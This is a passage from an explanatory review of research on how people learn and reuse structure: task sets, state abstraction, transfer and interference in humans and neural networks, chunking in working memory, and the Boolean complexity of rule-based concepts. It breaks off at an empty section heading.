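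This method fails if s leaves out something that matters. Someone might copy text with the Command key on their Mac at home and the Control key on their PC at work. If they ignore which computer they are using, each key sometimes works and sometimes doesn't, and neither estimate settles. They can solve this by keeping a separate estimate for every combination of computer and command. Collins and Frank (2013), in *Cognitive Control Over Learning*, call a learner that does this "flat". But a flat learner has to start from scratch on every new computer, even one that works exactly like the Mac.

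Collins and Frank propose that people learn task sets, which are bundles of rules that link situations to actions and that a person can reuse in a new context. All the Mac shortcuts together are one example. Task sets are latent, meaning the learner never sees them and has to infer them from feedback.

### Choosing between an old task set and a new one

The learner doesn't know in advance how many task sets there are. When a new context appears, the model gives each possibility a starting probability:

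P(known set i) = Nᵢ / (α + n)

P(new set) = α / (α + n)

Nᵢ is the number of earlier contexts that used set i, n is the total number of earlier contexts, and α is a positive number that controls how readily the learner starts a new set.

Suppose the context is the colour of an image, and someone has seen six colours. Four followed task set A (press key 1 for a circle and key 2 for a square) and two followed task set B (key 3 for a circle and key 4 for a square). If α is 1, a seventh colour has a 4/7 probability of following A, 2/7 of following B and 1/7 of following a new set. If α is 6, the probabilities are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

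Under this rule, the probability of each set depends on how many contexts it has applied in, not on how often the person has used it. If the two colours under B had come up a hundred times each and the four under A only ten times each, A would still be twice as likely as B. Collins and Frank (2016), in *Neural signature of hierarchically structured expectations predicts clustering and transfer*, therefore predict that people in a new context should first try rules that have worked in many contexts, even if they have used other rules more often.

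Feedback then changes the probabilities through Bayes' rule. Suppose the seventh colour appears on a circle, α is 1, and the learner knows both sets perfectly and presses key 1. Key 1 is certain to be right under A, certain to be wrong under B, and has a 50% chance of being right under a new set. If the key is right, the probability of A rises to 8/9 and that of a new set falls to 1/9. The learner can now press key 2 for a square without having seen a square in this colour. If the key is wrong, the probabilities become 4/5 for B and 1/5 for a new set.

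Exact calculation would require tracking every way of assigning past contexts to sets, which Collins and Frank consider too demanding for people. Their model instead assigns each trial to the most probable set and does not change the assignment later. Even so, it learned faster than a flat learner in a simulated task with 16 contexts, three stimuli and six actions. Half of the contexts followed one task set and half another, and the model created 2.16 sets on average.

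### Experiments on transfer and interference

Collins and Frank tested whether people build task sets even when they don't need to. They taught 33 people which of four keys to press for each of four images, each combining two features, such as a colour and a shape. After people had learned the correct keys, two new colours appeared with no break or announcement. The correct keys are shown below, using example shapes.

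| Colour | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Red (training) | 1 | 2 |
| Yellow (training) | 3 | 4 |
| Blue (test) | 1 | 2 |
| Green (test) | 1 | 4 |

Blue follows the same rules as red. Green takes one rule from red and one from yellow, so it needs a new task set. A flat learner should find blue and green equally hard, because both are new and every correct key was already correct for the same shape in training. Someone who has built task sets should learn blue faster. With green, they should also mistakenly press key 2 for the square after key 1 works for the circle, because that success suggests the red rules.

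The results showed both effects. Over the first five trials with each image, people were more accurate with blue than with green (p = 0.024). With green, their most common mistake was to press a key that would have been right for the same shape in another colour.

People could also have treated shape as the context, and then they would have had no task set to transfer to a new colour. Collins and Frank looked for signs of this in reaction times at the end of training, since people slow down when they change task sets. The 11 people with the largest slowdown for colour changes relative to shape changes showed both transfer and interference, while the 11 with the largest relative slowdown for shape changes showed neither. The other 11 also learned blue faster, although their reaction times showed no clear sign of task sets.

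In a second experiment, with 35 people, the researchers used each person's reaction times during training to decide whether the test would introduce new colours or new shapes. People again learned faster when old rules applied (p = 0.036). They made more of the predicted mistakes when the rules were mixed, but this time the full pattern of interference was not statistically reliable, so the evidence is stronger for transfer than for interference.

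Building task sets also slows learning. Collins (2017), in *The Cost of Structure Learning*, compared people learning four images in a task that let them build task sets with people in an equally difficult task that did not. People built task sets even though they didn't need them, and could later generalise from them. But they learned more slowly and made more errors when applying the rules, which Collins attributed to the effort of selecting an abstract rule. *Spontaneous Task Structure Formation Results in a Cost to Incidental Memory* reports that people who build task sets unprompted also remember the images themselves less well.

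### Reusing a whole task or its parts

A learner either reuses a whole task set or starts a new one, but many tasks share only some of their parts. A person who can play a song on the piano still has to learn the finger movements to play it on the guitar, but already knows which notes come next.

Franklin and Frank (2018), in *Compositional clustering in task structure learning*, distinguish a person's goal from how their actions move them. In a computer game, these would be the location of the goal and the effect of each key. In conjunctive reuse, the learner stores a goal and a set of key effects together and reuses them as a pair. In compositional reuse, the learner stores them separately and can combine a familiar goal with familiar key effects even if the two have never occurred together.

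Which method works better depends on how well one part of a game predicts the other. Suppose that in four earlier games the keys worked one way and the goal was on the left, and in two others the keys worked differently and the goal was on the right. In a new game, the player finds that the keys work as they did in the first four. If α is 1, a conjunctive learner gives the left-hand goal a probability of at least 4/5, while a compositional learner ignores the connection and gives it only 4/7. But if the goal is on the right, the conjunctive learner has to treat the whole game as new and relearn the keys. Franklin and Frank show that conjunctive reuse gains an advantage as the mutual information between goals and key effects increases.

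Franklin and Frank (2020), in *Generalizing to generalize*, tested people on navigation tasks that varied the connection between goals and movements. People tended to reuse goals and movements together when these had gone together before, and separately when they had not. When the evidence was ambiguous, their behaviour mixed the two kinds of reuse. So people learn from earlier tasks both the rules and which kind of reuse is likely to work.

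People also reuse sequences of actions. *Cognitive Control*, a review, gives the example of filling a carafe with water, a step in making both coffee and tea. Research on learning calls a reusable sequence an option, which is the same idea as the ready-made routines planners use to reach subgoals. Xia and Collins (2021), in *Temporal and State Abstractions for Efficient Learning, Transfer, and Composition in Humans*, tested whether people learn options and carry them into new contexts. In four experiments, people transferred both single rules and longer strategies built from them. The best model combined options with clusters of contexts. Flat models, and models with task sets but no multi-step options, could not explain the results.

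### Grouping states by value or by future rewards

A state abstraction groups the states of a task so that what is learned about one state applies to the whole group. *Minimal cross-trial generalization in learning the representation of an odor-guided choice task* gives the example of two campus cafeterias run by the same caterer. Someone who realises that the menus are always the same can treat the cafeterias as one state, so a good salad at one is a reason to visit the other.

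Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, compare two ways to form these groups. A reward-maximising abstraction keeps only the distinctions needed to earn the most in the current task. It may, for instance, merge all states that have the same best action. A reward-predictive abstraction merges states only if every sequence of actions leads to the same expected sequence of rewards from each of them. If φ(s) is the group containing state s, then

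E[R₁, …, Rₜ | s, a₁, …, aₜ] = E[R₁, …, Rₜ | φ(s), a₁, …, aₜ]

for every state and every sequence of actions.

In a small example based on theirs, a traveller moves around a three-by-three grid. Entering the right-hand column earns 1 point and ends the trip. Moving right is the best action everywhere, so a reward-maximising abstraction can put all nine squares in one group. A reward-predictive abstraction needs three groups, one for each column. If the traveller starts in the left column and moves right, up and right, the three groups correctly predict rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The single group doesn't distinguish the columns, so it gives every move to the right the average reward of 1/3 and predicts 1/3, 0 and 1/3.

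Now suppose the reward moves to the middle column. The traveller should go right from the left column and left from the right column. A single group doesn't allow this because every square in a group has the same action. The three column groups still work. The traveller has to learn new actions, but an action learned in one row applies to the same column in the other two.

The column groups still work after this change because they record only which squares behave alike. They would fail if the reward moved to the top row, since the traveller would then need to know the row. They also take more memory than the single group. "Always move right" has a policy complexity of zero, so a learner who cared only about saving information in the first task would have no reason to distinguish the columns.

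Lehnert and colleagues used computer simulations to test all 21,147 ways of grouping nine states. They scored each grouping on one task by how well it predicted rewards and by how much reward it earned, then tried the top 5% on each score in other tasks. The groupings that best predicted rewards earned more in the new tasks than those that had earned the most in the original task. This was true even in mazes where any grouping lost some useful information, although the advantage shrank when the groupings were limited to three groups.

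In another simulation, the learner faced 20 tasks built from two hidden groupings, and chose between old and new groupings with the same kind of prior that Collins and Frank used for task sets. It needed only those two groupings when they were reward-predictive, but at least four or five reward-maximising groupings to do as well, because a reward-maximising grouping that worked in one task often failed in the next.

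There is less evidence about people. In *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, people learned to match images with three features to the right fruit. Tracking every combination of features requires eight states, but a learner who knows which two features matter needs only four. As people learned, they increasingly used the smaller set of states to make their choices. This experiment shows that people drop irrelevant features within a task, but it doesn't show which groupings they keep when rewards change. Lehnert and colleagues call for experiments on this.

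### Transfer and interference in people and neural networks

Reusing old knowledge for a new task can damage the old knowledge. Holton, Braun and colleagues tested this in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (2025) with 305 people and a simple neural network for each person, trained on the same sequence of trials as that person. The task was to learn where six plants grew on a circular planet in summer and in winter. Each plant's winter location was a fixed angle from its summer one, for instance 120° clockwise.

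After 120 trials, six new plants appeared. For some people the angle stayed the same, for others it shifted by 30°, and for the rest it shifted by 180°. After another 120 trials, people returned to the original plants, this time without feedback on the winter locations.

People and networks both learned the new plants more easily when the angle was the same or only slightly different. But many people applied the new angle to the original plants after a 30° shift, while few did after a 180° shift. The networks showed this pattern more strongly, completely replacing the old angle after the 30° shift and keeping it intact after the 180° shift.

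The activity inside the networks explains the difference. After a small shift, a network represented both sets of plants along the same two dimensions, so adjusting the rule for one set changed it for the other. After a large shift, the network used two new dimensions at right angles to the old ones. It learned more slowly at first but kept what it had already learned.

Of the 80 people in the small-shift group who learned the new rule, 38 mostly used it when they returned to the original plants, and 42 mostly went back to the old rule. Holton and colleagues call the former lumpers and the latter splitters. They reproduced much of the difference in neural networks by changing the size of the initial weights. "Rich" networks start with small weights and form compact representations of the shared rule, while "lazy" networks start with large weights and keep the items more separate.

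| Measure | Splitters | Lumpers | Lazy networks | Rich networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in winter accuracy when the new plants appeared | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.43 | −0.17 |
| Accuracy on a plant with no winter feedback | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy for summer locations | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Lumpers were better at applying the rule to new plants, but worse at remembering each plant's summer location, which they had to memorise. They were also worse at remembering whether a plant first appeared in the first or second half of the experiment (76% correct, versus 90% for splitters). These results make it unlikely that lumpers were just paying more attention. But the experiment doesn't establish whether the same people would be lumpers in other tasks.

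The similarity between people and networks has limits. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, start from the opposite observation, that people can learn several tasks in succession with little interference and do worse when the tasks are mixed, whereas standard networks do better with mixed training. They closed this gap by adding two things to a standard network. One is a signal that indicates the current task and fades slowly, which makes mixed training harder. The other is a training step that strengthens the connections between this signal and the units that encode task-relevant information, which protects earlier tasks from being forgotten. This observation may be compatible with the results of Holton and colleagues, who also found little interference between very different rules.

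Menghi, Vigano' and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, found that people who alternated between two tasks did worse when the tasks had similar structures than when they had different ones. In the networks described in *The effects of task similarity during representation learning in brains*, similar structures sped up learning when the tasks also used identical dimensions, but caused interference when the dimensions were only similar. Similarity therefore helps only when the learner can treat the two tasks as the same or avoid confusing their differences.

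### Saving memory or exploiting shared structure

Task sets might exist because they save memory. A flat learner stores one link for every combination of context and stimulus. A learner with task sets stores one link from each context to its set, plus the rules within each set. Collins and Frank count the links for their training phase, and the same method gives totals for the full experiment and their simulation with 16 contexts.

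| Task | Links for a flat learner | Links with task sets |
|---|---|---|
| Training: 2 colours, 2 shapes, 2 sets | 4 | 6 |
| Training and test: 4 colours, 2 shapes, 3 sets | 8 | 10 |
| Simulation: 16 contexts, 3 stimuli, 2 sets | 48 | 22 |

In the experiment, people built task sets even though these took more memory than flat learning, so they can't have done it to save memory in that task. They might have a general habit of building task sets because it saves memory in everyday life, but this would still depend on whether contexts share rules. If every context had its own rules, task sets would need more links than flat learning, no matter how many contexts there were.

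When contexts share rules, even a learner with unlimited memory benefits from reusing them, because more memory does not remove the constraint of limited experience. A flat learner has to find the correct key for the blue circle and then for the blue square, while a learner with task sets can find the first and infer the second, which takes fewer trials.

The neural networks are also evidence against an explanation based on lack of memory. The results after the 180° shift showed that they had room for two separate rules, but after the 30° shift they still used the same dimensions for both because of the way they learn. Franklin and Frank's results support an explanation based on shared structure more directly, because people changed how they reused what they had learned when the relations between earlier tasks changed.

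Collins and Frank suggest that task sets might make a task easier, even without saving memory, by reducing confusion between similar images or by breaking a choice among four images into two simpler choices, first the colour and then the shape. Reaction times fit the idea of two steps. When the context changed, mistakes that fitted the wrong task set were faster than mistakes within the right one, as if people had sometimes responded before finishing the first step. But Collins later found that selecting a rule made learning slower, so dividing the choice this way doesn't seem to make the task easier overall.

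People's limits have a clearer effect on which task sets they build. In the training phase of *Motor Demands Constrain Cognitive Rule Structures*, people could use either colour or shape as the context, and the feedback favoured neither. They preferred the arrangement in which each task set used neighbouring fingers. Since both arrangements describe the task equally well, this preference comes from how people control their hands.

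*Structure inference in complex environments improves from childhood to adulthood* (2026) found that children and adolescents form coarser representations of how an environment is organised than adults do. Their smaller memory capacity could explain this, but so could having had fewer years to learn what kinds of structure to expect.

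## Chunking in working memory and sequence learning

Working memory holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it. Researchers can measure its limit by showing people more items than they can remember, but the result depends on what counts as one item.

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller proposed that people can hold seven plus or minus two chunks in memory. A chunk is several items stored or handled as one unit. Miller doubted that the limit was a fixed number of bits. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits and a binary digit carries 1, so with a fixed bit limit, someone who can remember seven decimal digits should also remember about 23 binary ones. People normally can't unless they recode the binary digits. Norris, Kalm and Hall (2019), in *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, retell Miller's best-known example, in which a researcher named Smith learned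 to read every three binary digits as one base-eight digit, so that 101 became 5. Smith could remember about 12 base-eight digits, and therefore about 36 binary ones.

William Chase and Herbert Simon applied the idea of chunking to chess in 1973. According to *Chunking in working memory via content-free labels* (Huang and Awh, 2018), the classic chess studies found that masters remember positions from real games much better than novices do, but remember random arrangements of pieces only about as well as novices. The masters' advantage therefore seems to come from knowing which groups of pieces recur in games and storing each group as one chunk, rather than from having more room in memory.

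In 2001 Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate of working memory capacity to about four chunks, based on tasks designed to stop people from grouping items. This could be consistent with Miller's estimate of seven if people usually have time to group items. For example, the number 1984527 has seven digits, but someone can store it as the four chunks 1984, 5, 2 and 7.

In *Simple and Complex Working Memory Tasks Allow Similar Benefits of Information Compression*, Mathy, Chekaf and Cowan (2018) tested this explanation with 94 students, who memorised sequences of coloured shapes. Some sequences had a short description, such as "all blue, squares before triangles, large before small", and others did not. In half of the blocks, students also had to check a sum before each shape, which should have left them no time to group the shapes. Students remembered 3.45 shapes on average without the sums and 1.94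 with them. But short descriptions made sequences easier to remember by a similar amount with and without the sums, so the sums must have reduced memory in some way other than by preventing chunking.

### Chunking as compression

An idealised case shows how a fixed number of bits can hold a varying number of items. Suppose a person can store 12 bits and sees colours from a set of eight. If the colours are independent, each takes 3 bits, so the person can store four. Now suppose the colours come only in four fixed pairs, such as red with green. Identifying a pair takes 2 bits, so 12 bits can hold six pairs, or twelve colours. This calculation excludes the memory used for the four pairs themselves, which the person has already learned.

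In *What's Magic About Magic Numbers?* (2012), Fabien Mathy and Jacob Feldman tested compression with lists of digits. People remembered a list better when it contained runs of rising or falling digits, such as 3456, which a person can store as "four digits up from 3". They estimated that people can hold three or four chunks after compression, which they considered equivalent to about seven typical digits. They did not explain how people compress the lists.

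*Compression in Visual Working Memory* (Brady, Konkle and Alvarez, 2009) came closer to the idealised case. On each trial, people saw eight colours for one second, in four discs with a ring around each. A second later, they had to say which colour had been in a particular place. The colours were paired at random for ten people, while for another ten, four pairs made up about 80% of the pairs shown.

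After nine blocks of 60 trials, the second group remembered 5.4 colours. In the tenth block the researchers made the pairs random, and the number fell to 3.0. The group that had seen random pairs throughout remembered 2.7 on average.

People don't seem to have remembered one colour of each pair and guessed the other. If they had, then when a disc had an unusual ring, they should have tended to name the ring's usual partner by mistake. Only 9% of their errors were of this kind, less than the 14% expected by chance. People also remembered the colours in unusual pairs better when the rest of the display contained common pairs. Compression predicts this, because a common pair takes up less room in memory and leaves more for the other colours.

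Brady and colleagues measured how much memory each pair takes up by using a code that gives frequent pairs short labels and rare pairs long ones. With the frequencies in the experiment, an ideal code needs about 2.2 bits for a common pair and 8.5 for a rare one. If all 56 possible pairs were equally likely, each would need 5.8. The more bits per display the researchers' learning model needed, the fewer colours people remembered (a correlation of −0.96 across blocks). The number of colours remembered multiplied by the bits per colour stayed close to 10 in both groups, even when the pairs became random. The value of 10 assumes that an independent colour takes 3 bits, but the product would stay about as constant under a different assumption.

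An ideal code uses more bits for rare pairs. Storing four of them takes 34 bits, compared with 23 for someone who expects all pairs equally. People who have learned the common pairs should therefore do worse than others when colours are paired at random. In a second experiment, with the paired colours side by side, the difference between the groups was too small to be reliable. Brady and colleagues suggest that people noticed the change and stopped relying on what they had learned.

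### Compression or reconstruction

Someone who remembers a pair of colours as one chunk might hold both colours in mind, or only a label for looking them up in long-term memory. Huang and Awh tested this by timing people's answers in a similar task. Fixed pairs raised the number of colours people remembered from 3.48 to 4.79, but also slowed their answers from 1,108 to 1,291 milliseconds. The pairs added 1.35 colours when people had 2.5 seconds to answer, but only 0.13 when they had one second. The results were similar with letters that formed short words. People seem to need extra time to unpack a chunk, which suggests that its contents are in long-term memory.

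Norris and colleagues considered the more serious possibility that familiar chunks don't save any room in working memory. People might store every word separately and use long-term memory only to repair what has faded, a process called redintegration. If the memory of "lisp" has faded, "list" may fit what remains almost as well, and people tend to recall "list" because it is more common. Similarly, someone who remembers "oil" and a trace of the next word could reconstruct the familiar pair "oil can".

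The two explanations make different predictions about the other words in a list. If "oil can" takes up one place in working memory instead of two, it leaves room for another word. If people only reconstruct "oil can", they should remember the other words no better.

In each of the first two experiments, 28 participants saw lists of seven words, of which none, two, four or six belonged to pairs they had practised. They repeated "the" aloud to prevent silent rehearsal, then picked each word they had seen from two options. In the first experiment, they recognised about 80% of the words in pairs and 73% of the single words, however many pairs the list contained. The results for single words were about 20 times more probable if the pairs did not improve memory for them than if they did. In the second experiment, participants practised the pairs more, and the results followed the same pattern.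 This is good evidence for reconstruction and against compression, at least for pairs of words.

In a third experiment, people had to recall the words in order. Recall of single words now improved as the number of pairs increased, but recall of paired words did not, although compression should help both. Most of the improvement was in the fifth position of lists with three pairs. A single word in such a list can only be in position 1, 3, 5 or 7, so remembering where the pairs were helps people place it.

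The pattern changed when Norris and colleagues used groups of three words.

| Task | Effect of pairs on single words | Effect of triples on single words |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | None | Better, but only with two triples in the list |
| Recall in order | Better, perhaps because pairs helped to place them | Better |

Norris and colleagues suggest that people compress only when the saving is larger than the effort of recoding. Suppose recoding a group uses as much capacity as 1.5 words. Replacing two words with one label frees one place, for a net loss of 0.5, while replacing three words frees two places, for a net gain of 0.5. They did not measure this effort, but earlier studies they review found that recoding takes time. In one, people trained for 28 sessions to convert groups of four binary digits into ordinary numbers. Training gave them a 50% advantage at a slow pace, but only 12%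 when the digits came four times as fast.

The triples mainly helped people remember the words that came after them. People store words as they arrive, and apparently can't go back and store earlier ones when a later chunk frees capacity. Brady's participants saw all the colours at once, which may be why common pairs helped them remember the rest of the display.

### Merging similar items

A person who has learned a pair of colours as a chunk can recover both exactly. Other forms of chunking are lossy and save memory by discarding some of the original information, as in rate-distortion theory. In *Chunking as a rational strategy for lossy data compression in visual working memory tasks*, Nassar, Helmers and Frank (2017) propose that people store similar colours as a single blend.

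In their model, a person has 15 bits to store five colours, each a position on a colour wheel. Stored separately, each colour gets three bits, which narrows it to an eighth of the wheel, or 45°. If two similar colours share a code, the person needs only four codes and can give three of them a fourth bit, which narrows each of those three to 22.5°. However, the person can no longer tell the two merged colours apart.

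The model merges any colours that are closer together than a set threshold. In simulations with two colours, merging only made memory worse. With five, a moderate threshold gave the smallest errors, and the benefit kept growing up to eight colours, the largest number tested. The benefit was much smaller when the colours were evenly spaced around the wheel. A program that adjusted the threshold after being told whether each answer was close enough soon found a good value.

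People saw five coloured bars for a fifth of a second and then reported the colour of one. As predicted, they did better overall but answered less precisely when the colours were similar. In data from earlier experiments, signs of merging increased with the number of items. Adding items puts more strain on memory without changing how the colours are related, so this is fairly direct evidence that limited capacity affects how people group things.

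A similar loss of detail may occur in memory for events. In *The Role of Event Number and Duration in Time-Compressed Memory Replay*, Leroy and D'Argembeau (2025) asked 72 people to watch short videos of everyday actions and replay them mentally. People replayed an action faster when it was part of a sequence than when they had seen it alone. The researchers suggest that people chunk each action and lose some of its detail, though faster replay is only indirect evidence of this.

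### Groups in random displays

Cowan's approach aims to measure capacity without grouping, so experimenters use brief displays of random colours. Chunharas and Brady (2026), in *Chunking, Attraction, Repulsion, and Ensemble Effects Are Ubiquitous in Visual Working Memory*, reanalysed 11 such datasets (137,986 trials) and found that people grouped the colours anyway.

In one of these experiments, 22 people saw up to six random colours for 150 milliseconds and then reported all of them in any order. If people stored each colour independently, their report of one would be within 90° of any other colour on the display half the time. With three colours, the second report was within 90° of the first colour 62.5% of the time, and the third report only 38.4% of the time. Mixing up the locations of two colours could explain why some reports were too similar, but not why others were too different.

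These percentages partly reflect the order in which people chose to answer. Someone with a perfect memory who always reported the two most similar colours first would produce the same kind of pattern. But Chunharas and Brady also found that people's first reports were closer together than the true colours, which the order can't explain. Across the other datasets, people remembered displays better when the colours were easier to group, and the colours they reported were systematically shifted towards or away from each other.

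The researchers explain the grouping with a model in which each colour also activates similar colours. The model adds up this activity across the colour wheel and stores the peaks. Two distant colours produce two peaks, while two similar colours can produce just one.

Random displays contain some colours that happen to be similar, but these clusters don't predict the colours in the next display. People are therefore imposing categories that don't correspond to any lasting structure in the experiment. Someone with unlimited memory would have no reason to blend the colours, so this is some of the clearest evidence that memory limits affect how people represent things. It is not conclusive, because neighbouring colours often belong together outside the laboratory. People may have learned to expect this and carried the expectation into the experiment, where it doesn't hold.

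### Chunks in sequences

Chunks can also save time. Someone who has learned that B always follows A can prepare to press B before it appears. Wu, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Chunking as a rational solution to the speed–accuracy trade-off*, treat a chunk as a bet on what comes next. Their model minimises

L = w Rt + (1 − w) Err

where Rt is the average reaction time, Err is the average error rate, and w is the importance of speed. The model starts with single keys. It repeatedly finds the two chunks that most often occur one after the other, and joins them if this lowers L.

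In one sequence they used, B follows A and D follows C with probability 0.9, while C follows B and A follows D with probability 0.7. Suppose anticipating a key saves 0.2 seconds and a person always presses the key they expect. Joining A and B then saves time worth 0.2w and adds errors worth 0.1(1 − w), so it is worthwhile when w is above 1/3. Joining B and C saves the same time but adds errors worth 0.3(1 − w), so it is worthwhile only when w is above 0.6. As speed becomes more important, the best chunks become longer. If B always followed A, joining them would add no errors and be worthwhile whenever speed mattered at all.

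The first experiment varied the sequence that people practised, and its analysis included 122 people. One group practised random keys, another a sequence containing the chunk AB, and a third a sequence containing ABC. Everyone then did the same test sequence. Compared with the random-key group, both other groups used AB more often in the test, and the ABC group also used ABC more often.

In the second experiment, 90 people practised the sequence with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. The researchers rewarded half of them for speed and half for accuracy. In a later test where everyone had the same instructions, people who had practised for speed used more chunks of two or three keys. Both the statistics of the sequence and people's goals therefore affect which chunks they form. The experiments did not vary memory capacity.

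Wu and colleagues measured chunking indirectly. They counted a key as part of a chunk when a person pressed it unusually fast, so they inferred chunks from the same speed that chunks are supposed to explain. Another of their measures did not show the expected change in the ABC group, and they did not compare their model with rival models of chunking. They note that simple associations between keys could explain the results of the first experiment but not, in their view, those of the second.

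### Chunks with slots

The chunk ABC is useful only when those three items occur in that order. Wu's (2025) doctoral thesis, *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo*, describes a model that forms more general patterns. When several chunks appear in similar contexts, the model groups them as possible values of a variable, a slot that any of them can fill. It can then use the variable as an element in larger chunks.

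For example, someone might hear "pass the salt please", "pass the bread please" and "pass the water please". Storing the three sentences separately takes 12 words. Storing "pass the ___ please" and a list of what can fill the slot takes seven entries: three words, one slot and three fillers. With ten fillers, the totals are 40 words and 14 entries. The pattern abstracts away the filler, so to remember a particular request, a person still has to store which filler it used. That takes about 1.6 bits if there are three equally likely fillers.

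A slot can also help people predict sentences they have never heard. If "salt" and "bread" also appear in "where is the ___", a learner can expect "water" to fit there too. Like task sets, slots would therefore help even someone with unlimited memory. But the guess can be wrong if words that share one context don't share another.

Wu also tested whether people learn abstract patterns in sequences. For instance, the sequences red-red-blue and green-green-yellow have no colours in common but follow the same pattern. People used such patterns to remember sequences more efficiently, and applied them to new ones.

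Wu then compared the model with people and with large language models on a recall task where carrying slots over to new sequences helped. The model's predictions tracked how long people took to recall the sequences. The language models transferred the slots less well than people did. The thesis dates from May 2025, so this result may not apply to current language models.

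## Why some rule-based concepts are harder to learn than others

Mathy and colleagues found that people remember a sequence of coloured shapes better when it has a short description. Concepts with short descriptions may likewise be easier to learn. Most people would learn "the black ones" faster than a group of objects with no obvious rule, but the difficulty of the cases in between is harder to predict. Psychologists often test explanations of this difficulty on six problems that Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published in 1961.

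### Six ways to divide eight objects

Each problem uses eight objects that differ in three features with two values each, such as colour (black or white), shape (triangle or square) and size (small or large). The experimenter puts four of the objects in a group, and people have to learn which four. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight objects, but most are the same problem with different features. "The black ones" and "the large ones", for example, both depend on a single feature. If such cases count as equivalent, only six types remain. The table shows three of them.

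| Object | Type I | Type II | Type VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small black triangle | In | In | In |
| Large black triangle | In | In | Out |
| Small black square | In | Out | Out |
| Large black square | In | Out | In |
| Small white triangle | Out | Out | Out |
| Large white triangle | Out | Out | In |
| Small white square | Out | In | In |
| Large white square | Out | In | Out |

Type I depends only on colour. In Type II, the group consists of the black triangles and the white squares. Colour alone doesn't help, because half of the black objects and half of the white ones are in the group, and the same is true of shape. Logicians call this relation exclusive-or, because an object belongs if it is black or square but not both. In Type VI, changing any one feature of an object moves it into or out of the group, so even knowing two features doesn't help.

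One version of Type III contains the small black objects and the large triangles. Type IV contains every object that has at least two of the features black, triangular and small. Type V contains the black objects, except that the large white square replaces the large black one.

People found Type I easiest and Type II next. Types III, IV and V were harder than these and about as hard as each other, and Type VI was the hardest. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, describe this order as well replicated.

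### The length of the shortest formula

Feldman proposed in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) that a concept's difficulty is proportional to its Boolean complexity, the length of the shortest formula using "and", "or" and "not" that picks out its members. A formula's length is the number of feature values in it, such as "black" or "small", counting repeats.

A formula can always list the members one by one, which takes 12 mentions for any of the six types. The list for Type I is

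(black and triangle and small) or (black and triangle and large) or (black and square and small) or (black and square and large)

The first two entries differ only in size, so they reduce to "black and triangle". The last two reduce to "black and square". These results differ only in shape, so they reduce to "black", which gives Type I a complexity of 1.

For Type II, removing size from the list gives

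(black and triangle) or (white and square)

which has a length of 4. No shorter formula exists. A formula that mentions colour only once can make being black count for membership or against it, but not both. In Type II it counts for membership in a triangle and against it in a square, so the formula has to mention colour twice. The same argument applies to shape.

In Type VI, no two members differ in just one feature, so nothing cancels. The formula can only be shortened by taking out a shared feature, here colour:

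(black and ((triangle and small) or (square and large))) or (white and ((triangle and large) or (square and small)))

This formula has a length of 10. Feldman found formulas of length 6 for Types III, IV and V, so the lengths matched the order of difficulty.

Six types are not many for testing a theory, so Feldman tested 41. Each type split objects with three or four features into two groups, the smaller of which had two to four objects. The 215 participants learned to recognise species of "amoebas" whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. For 10 to 20 seconds, a screen showed every possible amoeba, with members of the species in the upper half and the rest below. Participants then saw the amoebas one at a time and said whether each belonged to the species.

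Accuracy fell as complexity rose. People also did better when Feldman called the smaller set of amoebas the species than when he called the larger set the species. The two versions are equally complex, because negating a formula swaps "and" with "or" and reverses each feature value without changing the formula's length. Together, complexity and the choice of set explained about half of the variation in accuracy.

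Complexity explained between 37% and 98% of the variation within groups of concepts that had the same number of features and the same number of objects on the smaller side, after averaging the two versions of each concept. Some of these groups contained only three types, so a close fit in those groups means little. Feldman attributed the remaining variation to unknown strategies and processing factors.

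The effect of the smaller set may explain why people learn "black and triangular" more easily than "black or triangular", although the formulas are equally long. Of the four combinations of colour and shape, the first rule picks out one and the second picks out three. Researchers found this difference in difficulty in the 1960s, and many took it as evidence against logical complexity as an explanation of difficulty.

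### What counts as short

No known method finds the shortest formula quickly in every case, so Feldman used rules of thumb, which sometimes gave longer formulas. In *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, Vigo (2006) used a more systematic method and found shorter formulas for some of the six types. With the corrected lengths, complexity no longer predicts the order of difficulty.

The Type III category of small black objects and large triangles has a formula of length 4: (black and small) or (triangle and large). Goodman and colleagues give the same formula. Type III therefore ties with Type II in formula length, but people find it harder to learn. Type IV has a formula of length 5: (black and (triangle or small)) or (triangle and small). The corrected lengths change only the middle of the order, since Type I still has the shortest formula and Type VI the longest.

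A more serious problem is that a formula's length depends on which connectives it can use. If exclusive-or ("xor") counts as a single connective, Type II becomes "black xor square", with a length of 2. Type V becomes "black xor (square and large)" and Type VI becomes "black xor square xor large", both with a length of 3.

| Type | Order of difficulty for people | Feldman's length | Shortest with and, or, not | Shortest with xor added |
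|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | 3–5 (equal) | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | 3–5 (equal) | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| V | 3–5 (equal) | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | 6 | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Adding one connective to the description language gives Type VI, the hardest type for people to learn, a shorter description than Types III and IV. The choice of language matters less for very long descriptions, because translating from one general-purpose language into another adds at most a fixed amount to the length. But for rules of length 1 to 10, that fixed amount can be larger than the differences between their lengths.

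*The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) uses differences in how easily people learn concepts to infer which logical connectives they treat as basic. If people had exclusive-or as a basic connective, "circle or blue" and "circle xor blue" should be equally easy to learn. In the experiment, people learned "circle or blue" more easily, which is evidence that they don't treat exclusive-or as basic.

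### Learning a rule from examples

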